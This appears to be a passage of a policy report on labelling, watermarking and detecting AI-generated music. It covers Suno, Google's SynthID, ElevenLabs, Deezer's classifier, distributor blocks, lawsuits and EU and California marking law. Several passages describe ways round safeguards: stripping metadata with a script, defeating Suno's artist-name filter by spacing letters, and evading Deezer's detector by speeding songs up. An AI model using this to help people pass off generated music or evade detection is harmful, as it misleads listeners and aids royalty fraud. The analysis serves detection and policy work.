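Suno has a free public checker that looks for Content Credentials, the signed metadata Suno attaches when a user downloads a song. It doesn't look for a watermark. People can upload a file of up to 100 MB or paste a public link on the Suno Credentials page. Songs downloaded before Suno introduced the credentials don't have them.

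Suno tells users that this label stays with the file wherever it's shared, but that is true only if every program that handles the file preserves the metadata.

A streaming service can automate Suno's check, whereas Google bans bulk checks on its public Detector. Developers can send files to Suno's checker through a free interface, which returns one of three verdicts: verified as Suno, no Suno provenance, or inconclusive. Suno limits the rate of requests, but the employee could still build the check into her service's upload process. She could also use any other software that reads the C2PA standard, without Suno's help. These checks would catch people who upload their songs unchanged. They would do little about someone who releases thousands of songs to collect royalties, because that person can strip the metadata from every song with one short script.

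ElevenLabs' Audio Detector checks the sound itself. Signed-in users can upload a file for free, and ElevenLabs reports a match if the tool finds the company's SynthID mark or if its older AI Speech Classifier identifies the audio. The classifier could help with unmarked speech from before June 2026. It is less promising for Eleven Music songs from the same period because it was built for speech and may work poorly on singing with instruments.

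### Why Google can't read ElevenLabs' SynthID marks

Google and ElevenLabs use the same watermarking technology, but according to ElevenLabs' help page, Gemini, Search and Chrome can't yet detect its marks. The toy scheme shows how this can happen. Suppose both companies use it at the same strength, but each has its own secret list. The lists disagree on about half of their entries, so when Google's detector checks an ElevenLabs song, the products cancel out. A thirty-second song then scores about zero, instead of the 11.5 it would average with the right list. Google's detector would flag one such song in a thousand, the same rate as for songs with no watermark.

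The details must differ for SynthID's neural networks, and ElevenLabs has not said whether it has its own version of those networks or only its own payload. If only the payload is separate, Google's detector might already find ElevenLabs' mark, but Google would still have to decide to report it.

Keeping the marks separate is safer, because if every SynthID customer used the same secret, a leak at one company would help attackers remove or forge the marks of all the others. Separate marks also show which company made a file, which Fletcher gives as one of ElevenLabs' reasons for having its own detector. Combining detectors would also increase false positives. A joint tool that ran five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag about 0.5% of unmarked songs unless someone raised the thresholds.

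A joint tool is possible, because Google's public Detector already reads other companies' marks, but Google needs an agreement with each company. Until it has one with ElevenLabs, an employee who wants to rule out SynthID in a song has to check at least two websites, and she still won't learn whether the song came from Suno.

Content Credentials avoid this problem because the companies agreed on a common format that anyone can read. Fletcher hopes to combine the two approaches by getting SynthID onto C2PA's list of *soft bindings*, which are watermarks or fingerprints that lead back to credentials a file has lost. Software would read an identifier from the sound, look it up in a database and reattach the signed record. If this worked for music, the employee could still recover the shanty's history after Tom converted it to another format. She would still need access to a detector for the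 mark, and somebody would have to maintain the database.

### Sharing fingerprints with streaming services

A shared fingerprint database could identify a Suno song even if Tom had removed the metadata and the watermark. A neural codec that destroyed the watermark would probably preserve the melody, rhythm and strongest frequencies, so the database could still match the song.

Shulman seems to have had roughly this kind of database in mind in August, but he gave no details about how the system would work or which distributors would get access.

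Suno could keep the database smaller by storing only songs that users had downloaded, but it would then miss copies that people recorded from the website, which are among the copies Suno most wants to find. Storing every song would avoid this gap but increase the chance of accidental matches.

Suno already uses Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, and Musixmatch, a lyrics company, to check whether the audio and lyrics that users bring to Suno belong to somebody else. Suno's *Safety Center* also describes checks on "user submitted content". These checks might stop Nadia from uploading an Orla Finch recording and asking for a shanty version. But a streaming service can't use them to tell that Suno made the finished song, and they don't compare that song with existing music, which Google says its output filter does.

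Shared fingerprints also would not necessarily lead to labels for listeners. Shulman wrote that artists and platforms should decide what to disclose, so a distributor could use the database to catch fraud without telling the public which songs came from Suno.

Fletcher reports that ElevenLabs can trace audio back to the user who generated it, so that the company can act against misuse. Tracing helps ElevenLabs investigate a complaint, but it doesn't give distributors a database to search.

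### Limits on downloads

A company can also make it harder to pass off a song as human work by limiting downloads. On 3 September 2026, Suno introduced the download limits it had announced in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Free users get seven downloads in total. Pro subscribers get 20 a month and Premier subscribers get 60, and both can buy more. Paying users previously had no limit.

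According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song counts once toward the download limit, even if the user downloads it in several formats or as separate vocal and instrument stems. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. The limits also apply to songs made before September, but users can still play and share all their songs on Suno itself.

Suno says that the caps will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music", but Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing software. Under the caps, someone who wants to release 1,000 songs a month would need 50 Pro accounts or 17 Premier accounts, either of which would cost about $400 to $500. This is a real obstacle, especially if Suno closes accounts that seem to belong to the same person. But if all 1,000 songs can be downloaded through Studio, one Premier subscription at $24 to $30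 is enough.

The caps also do little to limit the total number of songs users could download from Suno. The company has more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). If they were all on the cheaper plan, they could download 40 million songs a month. Deezer receives about 2.7 million AI-generated tracks a month from all generators together. So the caps may discourage individual spammers, but they would still allow the present volume of uploads.

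They would be more useful combined with the watermark described in Suno's terms. Free users may keep their seven songs only for personal use, so a distributor that could read the subscription tier from a file could reject a free user's song without deciding whether AI music is acceptable in general. Suno also forbids recording songs from its site or extracting them with other software, but Music Business Worldwide notes that the company hasn't explained how it would detect this.

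Udio went further and disabled downloads entirely after it settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025, so users could listen to their songs only inside the service. Tom could still record a song from a loudspeaker and release it. A streaming service that recognized the song would know it shouldn't have left Udio, but the download ban doesn't help the streaming service recognize it. Songs that people downloaded before the change are also still in circulation.

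Stability AI can't impose limits of this kind on all of its music models, because it has released some versions of Stable Audio for people to run on their own computers. Songs made this way don't pass through a company that could count them or store their fingerprints.

### When a prompt names an artist

Suno has described its rule on named artists in several ways. In 2024, it said its models didn't recognize references to other artists. In a statement that Music Business Worldwide reported in July 2026, it said it had filters that "block or prevent" users from entering the names of artists, songs or albums. Shulman wrote in August that Suno removes an artist's name and redirects the request towards "descriptive musical characteristics". In September, Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios the company still blocked direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

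If Nadia asks for a shanty in the style of Orla Finch, blocking the request gives her no song, while redirecting it might give her a slow one with harmonium and a low, hoarse voice. Suno's system can only produce that description if some part of it contains information about what Finch sounds like.

Suno also says that it deliberately left artists' names out of its training metadata, the descriptions attached to the music its models learn from. That could be true even if using a name in a prompt affects the results, because a language model could turn "Orla Finch" into a description before the music model receives the prompt. The music model would then never need to learn her name. Leaving names out makes it harder to ask for a singer directly, but it doesn't remove her voice from the training recordings.

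#### The class action over musicians' identities

On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in Boston. They accuse Suno of making money from their names and identities without permission. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that the complaint contains no copyright claim.

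Their main evidence is the songs Suno produced when given artists' names. Entering "jason isbell" into the v5 model produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell", which Suno described as having a fingerpicked acoustic guitar. The musicians say the song imitated Isbell's clear voice and country twang. Entering the name of David Lowery's band, Camper Van Beethoven, into v5.5 produced quirky late-1980s alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle. The complaint includes about 20 more examples. The musicians also allege that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name, and that marketers paid by Suno have published instructions for doing so.

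Suno told Axios that the claims are without merit. The redirection it described in August could explain the examples without deliberate imitation. The system would replace the name "jason isbell" with something like "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter", and the result would resemble Isbell about as much as it resembles many other Americana singers.

Whether that defense is adequate depends on what the musicians have to prove. If they have to show that Suno copied Isbell's voice, a handful of songs chosen by their lawyers is weak evidence. But the musicians also object that Suno accepts a name and sells the user a song based on it. Redirection doesn't answer this objection very well, because Suno still uses the name to decide what the song should sound like.

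The musicians don't claim to own Americana, the blues or any other style, and say that anyone may make such music, including machines. So if Nadia wrote the description of Finch's music herself, the case that Finch's name was misused would be much weaker, even if she received the same song. Drawing the line at the use of a name protects something valuable to a musician. Fans search for Finch by name, and a company that answers the search with its own product may profit from a reputation she built.

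Stricter filters would prevent some of this, but they would also block some legitimate prompts. A filter could remove spaces before looking for names, but some artists' names are also ordinary words. The complaint's examples include The Chicks, and a filter that blocked every use of that name would also block a children's song about the chicks in a farmyard. Software that considers the rest of the prompt could do better, though it would sometimes make mistakes.

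The tests with Isbell's and Camper Van Beethoven's names used models that Suno retired when it launched v6. Brody says Suno trained the newer models on licensed Warner music and data about users' preferences, and on nothing from Universal or Sony. The change in training data may affect which singers the models can imitate, but nobody appears to have published a systematic test of v6 with artists' names.

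In a separate claim, the musicians allege that Suno violated an Illinois privacy law by measuring and storing features of individual singers' voices, such as pitch and breathing, without written consent. A watermark or prompt filter would not affect that claim, because the alleged conduct took place before anyone asked for a song.

#### Artists who choose to take part

An artist's consent would avoid much of the dispute, but a record company may not be able to give it for them. The musicians suing Suno argue that permission to use a recording doesn't include permission to use the performer's identity. Suno's deal with Warner Music lets artists and songwriters control whether new AI songs use their names, likenesses and voices. The musicians point out that this protects only those who take part, and Isbell isn't covered.

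Suno plans products built around individual artists who opt in and get paid. It had not yet released them when it launched v6, although Axios reports that the singer Ali Gatie was already letting fans remix his songs by changing the lyrics and production.

Udio has also signed a deal with Warner. Sacra's *Udio Warner Licensed AI Music Deal* describes a service planned for 2026 for remixes, covers and new songs, in which artists opt in and share the revenue. In September, Warner's chief executive listed Udio and Stability AI among the partners that had not yet launched services for remixing and interacting with music, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

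ElevenLabs has licensing deals with Kobalt and Merlin, two organizations that represent independent music rights, as PYMNTS reports in *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*. A Kobalt representative told TechCrunch that its artists must opt in before anyone licenses their music for AI, according to Dataconomy. This consent covers the use of songs, but it doesn't by itself determine whether Nadia may put one of those artists' names in a prompt or ask for the artist's voice.

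### The songs that Suno copied

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued Suno over six works, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". A Munich court largely ruled in GEMA's favor on 31 July 2026. Keeping out artists' names would not have prevented the copying at issue.

*KI-Flash* (2026), an analysis of the full judgment by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, reports that each of GEMA's prompts contained only the original lyrics, the title and the desired musical style. GEMA gave no instructions about the melody, but Suno's v3.5 and v4 models produced songs that reproduced or recognizably adapted it. The judges, who listened to the tracks during the hearing, concluded that the models had memorized the works. They held Suno, not the users, responsible for the results because such simple prompts didn't determine the notes.

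GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* probably overstates the similarity when it calls the generated songs indistinguishable from the originals, since the court also dealt with outputs that were recognizable adaptations. A song can still take the tune of "Daddy Cool" without being indistinguishable from it.

GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts for each work, so a small test can easily miss copying. Suppose a model copies a particular song once in every 176 attempts. Someone who generated 20 tracks would see no copy 89% of the time, and someone who generated 300 would see none 18% of the time. If users made a million such requests, the model would produce about 5,700 copies.

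GEMA also argued that Suno made the works available to the public at a time of the user's choosing. The court wasn't convinced, because some copies might take 176 identical prompts to obtain, but it ruled for GEMA under a different right of public communication.

The judges refused Suno's requests for a court-appointed music expert and a referral to the EU's highest court. They also rejected its argument that US law allowed the training as fair use. GEMA says Suno has consistently denied owing license fees. The judgment is not final.

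The lyric checks that Suno now describes could stop prompts like GEMA's, because those prompts included the original lyrics. A filter on finished songs might catch a copied melody even if the words were different. But the court held that the memorized works inside the models were themselves infringing copies, regardless of what users generated, and neither filter removes those works from a model. Suno has since retired v3.5 and v4, so they are no longer used on its platform, but that doesn't show whether v6 has memorized songs too.

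### The companies compared

The table is current as of early December 2026 and gives the date of each measure or announcement where there is one. "Not disclosed" means the company has not said. "Not researched" means this report did not check, and the company may well have such a measure.

| Company | Watermark | Public checker | Fingerprint sharing | Limits on downloads | Named artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
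| Google (Lyria in Gemini) | SynthID, since February 2026 | Gemini, for audio since February 2026; public SynthID Detector, since October 2026 | Not disclosed | Users can download songs; any cap not researched | Name serves as broad inspiration, February 2026 |
| Suno | Claimed in March 2024; new one promised in August 2026, launch not confirmed | Yes, but reads only Content Credentials; undated | Promised in August 2026, launch not confirmed | Since 3 September 2026: 7 in total (free), 20 a month (Pro), 60 a month (Premier); no limit in Studio | Suno says it removes or blocks names, August and September 2026; musicians dispute this |
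| Udio | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | No downloads, following the October 2025 settlement | Not researched |
| ElevenLabs | SynthID on speech since June 2026; music due in July 2026, not confirmed | Audio Detector, since June 2026; reads only ElevenLabs' marks | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Stability AI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | None possible for models that people run themselves; other products not researched | Not researched |

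## What streaming services and the law ask for

Suppose Tom sends the shanty to TuneCore, a distributor that delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services. The file probably still carries Google's SynthID watermark, but no distributor or major streaming service appears to have announced that it checks for it. These companies either ask the uploader whether AI made a song or run an AI-music classifier.

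### Asking the uploader

Apple and Spotify have chosen voluntary labels, according to AInauten's *Deezer launches an AI music detector for other streaming services*. *Dream machine* (2026), an overview of AI in the creative industries, describes Spotify's label as a creator's disclosure shown in the player. Tom is passing the shanty off as his band's work, so he wouldn't disclose that he used Lyria.

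*Dream machine* also lists an automated AI detection tool at YouTube and cites a false positive as a sign of its current limits. Google owns YouTube and could also check every upload for SynthID, but it doesn't appear to have said it does this for music. Other services would need Google's cooperation to do the same, because Google bans bulk checks on its public Detector.

Many AI songs have already reached listeners who don't know the songs are AI-generated. Deezer (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. These are different groups, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical. Deezer doesn't report how many of the tracks carried a label on the old service. Still, the gap is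 wide enough to suggest that voluntary labels leave many listeners uninformed.

### How Deezer finds a song with no watermark

Deezer has run its own classifier on new music since January 2025. It says the classifier looks for artifacts that generators leave in the sound, which are usually inaudible and rare in recorded music. The artifacts differ between generators, so the classifier can also identify which one made a song.

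Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain where one kind of artifact comes from. (Two of the six authors work at Deezer.) Most music generators work on a compressed description of a song and expand it into a waveform at the end. Many do this with *transposed convolutions*, which space out the values they receive and fill the gaps using a fixed set of weights. Applying the same weights at regular intervals adds a little energy at evenly spaced frequencies.

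The network's design determines where these peaks appear. A step that receives *f* values per second and outputs *k* times as many creates ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, spaced *f* Hz apart and starting at zero. For example, a step that turns 11,025 values per second into 44,100 (*k* = 4) creates three peaks, at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 Hz. Real generators stack several such steps, which gives a denser pattern. Dugelay and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the same network design left peaks in the same places even after training on different music.

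The published detector averages a song's spectrogram over time. This blurs the changing notes together but leaves the peaks visible, because their frequencies stay fixed. The software then subtracts a smooth baseline, keeps the range from 5 to 16 kHz, and passes the result to a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The detector was more than 99% accurate in its developers' tests.

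Its main weakness is that speeding a song up or slowing it down, as people often do on TikTok, moves the peaks away from where the detector looks for them. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested Deezer's published method on generated tracks shifted by one or two semitones and played 10% faster or slower. The method missed 93.6% of them, compared with 2.8% of unaltered tracks.

Dugelay and colleagues fix this for speed changes by putting the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Playing a song 10% faster multiplies every frequency by 1.1, and since log(1.1*f*) = log *f* + log 1.1, the whole pattern shifts by log 1.1 without changing shape. Their detector slides a reference pattern across the song's frequencies and uses the best match, whose position also shows how much the speed was changed. They report near-perfect detection of sped-up and slowed-down songs, but they trained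 and tested the detector on songs from Suno and Udio. Deezer hasn't said whether its own classifier works this way.

### Would it catch a Lyria song?

Deezer doesn't name Lyria among the generators it detects. It gave Suno and Udio as examples in July 2026, and its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) added Riffusion in October. Google bought Riffusion, by then renamed ProducerAI, days after launching Lyria 3, according to *Gemini’s Music Generator*. But a classifier that detects Riffusion's songs won't necessarily detect Lyria's.

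The list contains only examples, so Deezer may already detect Lyria songs. Deezer says it can add detection for practically any similar generator if it has songs to learn from, and it could make those in Gemini, as anyone can. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in Value The Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* that the tool needs updating every day, and describes making songs with the generators to do this.

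Without such examples, the published method might do very badly. Liu and colleagues tested it on clips from Lyria RealTime, an earlier Google model that generates music continuously as the user steers it. They trained each detector twice, once with Lyria RealTime clips among the examples and once without. They also ran the detectors on 8,672 human recordings uploaded before 2010, from an archive they hadn't used in training.

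| Detector | Lyria RealTime clips missed, if trained on them | Clips missed, if not | Unfamiliar human songs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 15.6% | 97.3% | 5.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 40.1% | 56.5% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.3% | 30.5% | 60.3% |
| AST | 0.0% | 7.4% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |

ResNet18+Spec detected every Lyria RealTime clip without having been trained on any, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar human songs as AI-generated, so a streaming service couldn't use it as is. Deezer's method wrongly flagged far fewer human songs but missed almost everything from a generator it hadn't been trained on. For a company that labels other people's work, missing AI songs is probably better than mislabeling human ones.

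Lyria 3 is a different model from Lyria RealTime, so these numbers aren't estimates for Nadia's shanty. But they show that a detector's results on Suno are a poor guide to how well it detects music from Google's models. Ircam Amplify, a commercial detector in the same test, missed none of the Suno songs but 79.2% of the Lyria RealTime clips.

A classifier may need only a few examples to learn to detect a new generator. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) trains a small separate classifier for each generator and flags a track if any of them exceeds its threshold. With the overall false positive rate set at 5%, the system caught an average of 57.2% of tracks from generators it hadn't learned. After training on 25 tracks from a new generator, it caught 93.2%. Lyria wasn't one of the twelve generators used, but anyone with a Gemini account could make 25 Lyria songs to train on.

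Each added classifier is another chance to flag a human song by mistake, so Du and colleagues tighten all the thresholds as the collection grows. For *m* classifiers with independent errors and an overall false positive rate of α, each one may have a rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*)

With twelve classifiers and an overall false-positive rate of α = 5%, each classifier can wrongly flag about 0.43% of human-made songs. But an overall rate of 5% is too high for a streaming service, which would wrongly flag 4,000 of every 80,000 human-made songs. At an overall rate of 0.01%, each of the twelve classifiers could flag only about one human-made song in 120,000. Developers would need several hundred thousand human-made songs just to set the thresholds. A streaming service has that many, but a university lab usually doesn't.

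### Deezer's figures

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published on 21 July, reports that the service receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days in June, these tracks made up more than half of all uploads. Ten months earlier, Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) reported just over 30,000 a day.

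Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning they were faked to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalog. If the 85% still holds, real listeners playing AI-generated music account for roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. However, Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the figures don't show how popular they would be if Deezer treated them like other music.

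Deezer claims that its classifier misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. In a day with 90,000 generated and 80,000 human-made tracks, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than eight human-made ones. These results would be excellent, and much better than those of the hypothetical classifier in the first section. But Deezer hasn't said which generators or edits its test included. If the test covered only unaltered songs from well-known generators, the true miss rate could be much higher. Deezer couldn't see this in its own statistics, because the 90,000 doesn't include songs the classifier misses.

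An independent test of the public research version found weaker results. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) measured a true positive rate of 96.8% on Suno songs, 87.5% on Udio songs, and only 33.2% on a mixture from nine other sources. The false positive rate was 2.0% on music from a public archive and 21.1% on a smaller set of human recordings chosen to be difficult. Oh points out that Deezer runs a different version on uploads, so the test doesn't refute Deezer's claims. The results are a good reason to run the same test on the version Deezer uses.

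Deezer applies its tag to albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors. This should help when a band has one odd-sounding song among eleven ordinary ones, but less when the band processes every song in the same unusual way, because the classifier might make the same mistake throughout the album.

If Deezer detected AI-generated music on Tom's album, it would label the album and not recommend it. Since July, Deezer has also said it will remove AI tracks that are used for streaming fraud or that nobody has played for six months. In October, it promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 that lets users hide AI-generated music from their search results.

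Deezer's label covers only fully AI-generated music. If Tom's band keeps Lyria's accordion part and records the rest, Deezer's policy doesn't require a tag, although 80% of respondents to its survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music too. Such songs are also harder to detect. Liu and colleagues had an AI model remix human recordings, and Deezer's published method missed 36.8% of the remixes. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* cites work in which detectors that separate a song's stems and test each one failed on mixtures of human and AI stems.

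### Believe and TuneCore

The shanty might never reach Deezer, because TuneCore and its parent company, Believe, run their own checks. On 30 April 2026, Believe announced that both companies were automatically blocking tracks made partly or fully with unlicensed AI generators, which it calls "pirate studios". Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, describes the company's detection technology as "99% reliable" in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*.

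That could mean that the software catches 99% of generated songs, which wouldn't measure how often it wrongly flags human-made ones. It could also mean a false positive rate of 1%, in which case Believe would block 100 of every 10,000 human-made songs, while Deezer claims to flag fewer than one. The consequences are also worse than at Deezer, where a wrongly flagged song stays available. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe has developed software that detects AI-made music with 98% accuracy* reported a similar claim for Believe's earlier tool, AI Radar. About six months before AI Radar launched, Ladegaillerie said that existing technology could already reach 99.9%.

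Believe's rule also requires more from the software than Deezer's does, because Believe accepts songs from some generators and rejects others, so the software has to identify which generator made a song. In April, Believe rejected Suno but signed agreements with Udio and ElevenLabs. Believe (2026) announced on 8 September that songs from Suno's new industry partner model would become eligible, so its software may now have to distinguish between Suno models.

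A watermark would make that much easier. Suno writes in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* that it "recently introduced" audio watermarking and fingerprinting, and that these will apply to music distributed through the two companies. This is firmer than its promise in August, though Suno doesn't say there whether Believe can read the watermark.

Google seems to be among the approved companies. *The Great AI Music Sorting Has Begun in 2026*, a blog post that draws on Music Business Worldwide, reports that Believe will offer Google's Flow Music to its artists. Believe probably wouldn't promote a tool and then block songs made with it. However, the agreement may not cover songs from the Gemini app, and Believe doesn't appear to have said how it treats them. If Tom's shanty got through, he wouldn't know whether TuneCore accepts Lyria songs or its classifier doesn't recognize them.

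### What the EU AI Act requires of Google

Neither the streaming services' labels nor Believe's block is a legal requirement. The EU's main rule on marking, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, applies to companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text. They must make sure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's material, but generating a shanty from a sentence clearly falls outside both exceptions.

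The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Under an amendment that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, providers of systems that were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026. Lyria 3 had been in Gemini since February, so the later date should apply to it. It is less clear which date applies to Lyria 3.5, because Google released it in Flow Music four days before the August cutoff but added it to Gemini a month after. The answer depends on whether Gemini with a new music model legally counts as the same system, and it matters only for songs made between August and December.

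SynthID is machine-readable in the ordinary sense, and Google has promised to put it in every song from the app. People can detect it with Gemini or the public Detector. The four adjectives are harder to assess. Google designed the mark to be robust but has published no error rates for music to show whether it is. Interoperability looks like the weakest point, because another company's detector can't read Google's mark unless Google cooperates. The public Detector helps by reading marks from several companies, but it is still Google's tool.

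A voluntary code of practice gives some of the details, and Google has announced that it is signing it. The European Commission's second draft, from March 2026, called for two layers of marking, a watermark and digitally signed metadata, with fingerprints and logs optional. In February Google promised only the watermark for Gemini songs, so to follow the draft it would have to add signed metadata such as Content Credentials.

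Breaking the marking rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have ruled on whether Google's marking of Lyria songs satisfies the Act.

Article 50(2) doesn't require Deezer or Spotify to look for the mark. Another part of Article 50, which might affect Tom, requires people who use AI professionally to disclose *deepfakes*, including generated audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely seem authentic. If Tom's band released a song in a voice very close to Orla Finch's, they might have to disclose that it was AI-generated. An ordinary shanty that doesn't imitate a real person's voice probably wouldn't count as a deepfake.

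### What California requires of Google

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is more specific about what a hidden mark must contain. It applies to Google and other companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a later law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026.

The company must put a *latent disclosure*, a hidden mark, in the images, video and audio that its system creates. It must also offer a free tool that detects the mark. The table compares the main requirements with what Google has published about Lyria songs.

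| California's requirement | Google's published measures |
|---|---|
| A hidden mark that conveys the company's name | SynthID; the Detector's sample result names Google |
| The system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier | Not disclosed for songs |
| A mark that is permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible | SynthID is meant to survive common edits; no error rates for music |
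| A free, public tool that checks audio | Gemini and the SynthID Detector |
| A way for other software to use the tool | The service Google announced in May 2026 took only images |
| No collection of personal information from the tool's users, with a narrow exception for feedback | Both tools require users to sign in |

The requirement in the second row may be the hardest to meet. The law lets the mark convey the details through a link to a permanent website, so the watermark could carry just an identifier, and Google could store the rest. A 40-bit identifier could number about a trillion songs. In the toy scheme from earlier, a detector would read all 40 bits correctly in only about a quarter of thirty-second songs, but in almost all three-minute songs. A better watermark with error correction would do better on short songs, and Google may already have one. Google could also put the details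 in metadata, which has enough space, but Tom can strip metadata in seconds. The law requires the details only to the extent that this is "technically feasible and reasonable", so Google could argue that a short song can't hold them all.

The requirement about other software directly affects the streaming service's employee. SB 942 says the tool must support an interface that lets people use it without visiting the company's website. Google's cloud service might qualify for images once it is open to everyone, but Google doesn't appear to have announced anything similar for songs. The law allows reasonable limits on access to protect the system's security. Google could defend its daily caps that way, since unlimited checks would help people like Tom find out which edits remove the mark. Security seems a weaker justification for having no audio interface at all.

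The sign-in requirement raises a similar question, because an account identifies the person using the tool, and the law bars the company from collecting or retaining personal information from those users. Google might answer that it collects the information for the account and not for the check. Its practice of deleting uploads after each check fits better with a separate rule against keeping the files longer than necessary.

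Companies must also let users add a notice that people can perceive, which for a song might be a spoken line at the start. Google described no such option in its February announcement. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the hidden mark working, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the mark. These licensing rules would matter for firms like Artlist that build products on Lyria.

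Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, but none appears to have done so over Lyria.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will require large online platforms to check whether the content they distribute carries provenance data and to tell users when it does, and will bar them from knowingly removing that data. The category covers social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users, and probably includes YouTube. Spotify and Deezer are harder to classify, because most of their music comes from distributors and labels instead of directly from users.

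Even YouTube may not have to look for SynthID. The duty covers provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials fit that description well, but SynthID is Google's own technology. So if Tom uploads the shanty to YouTube in January with only its SynthID watermark, the new rule may not require YouTube to disclose that AI made it.
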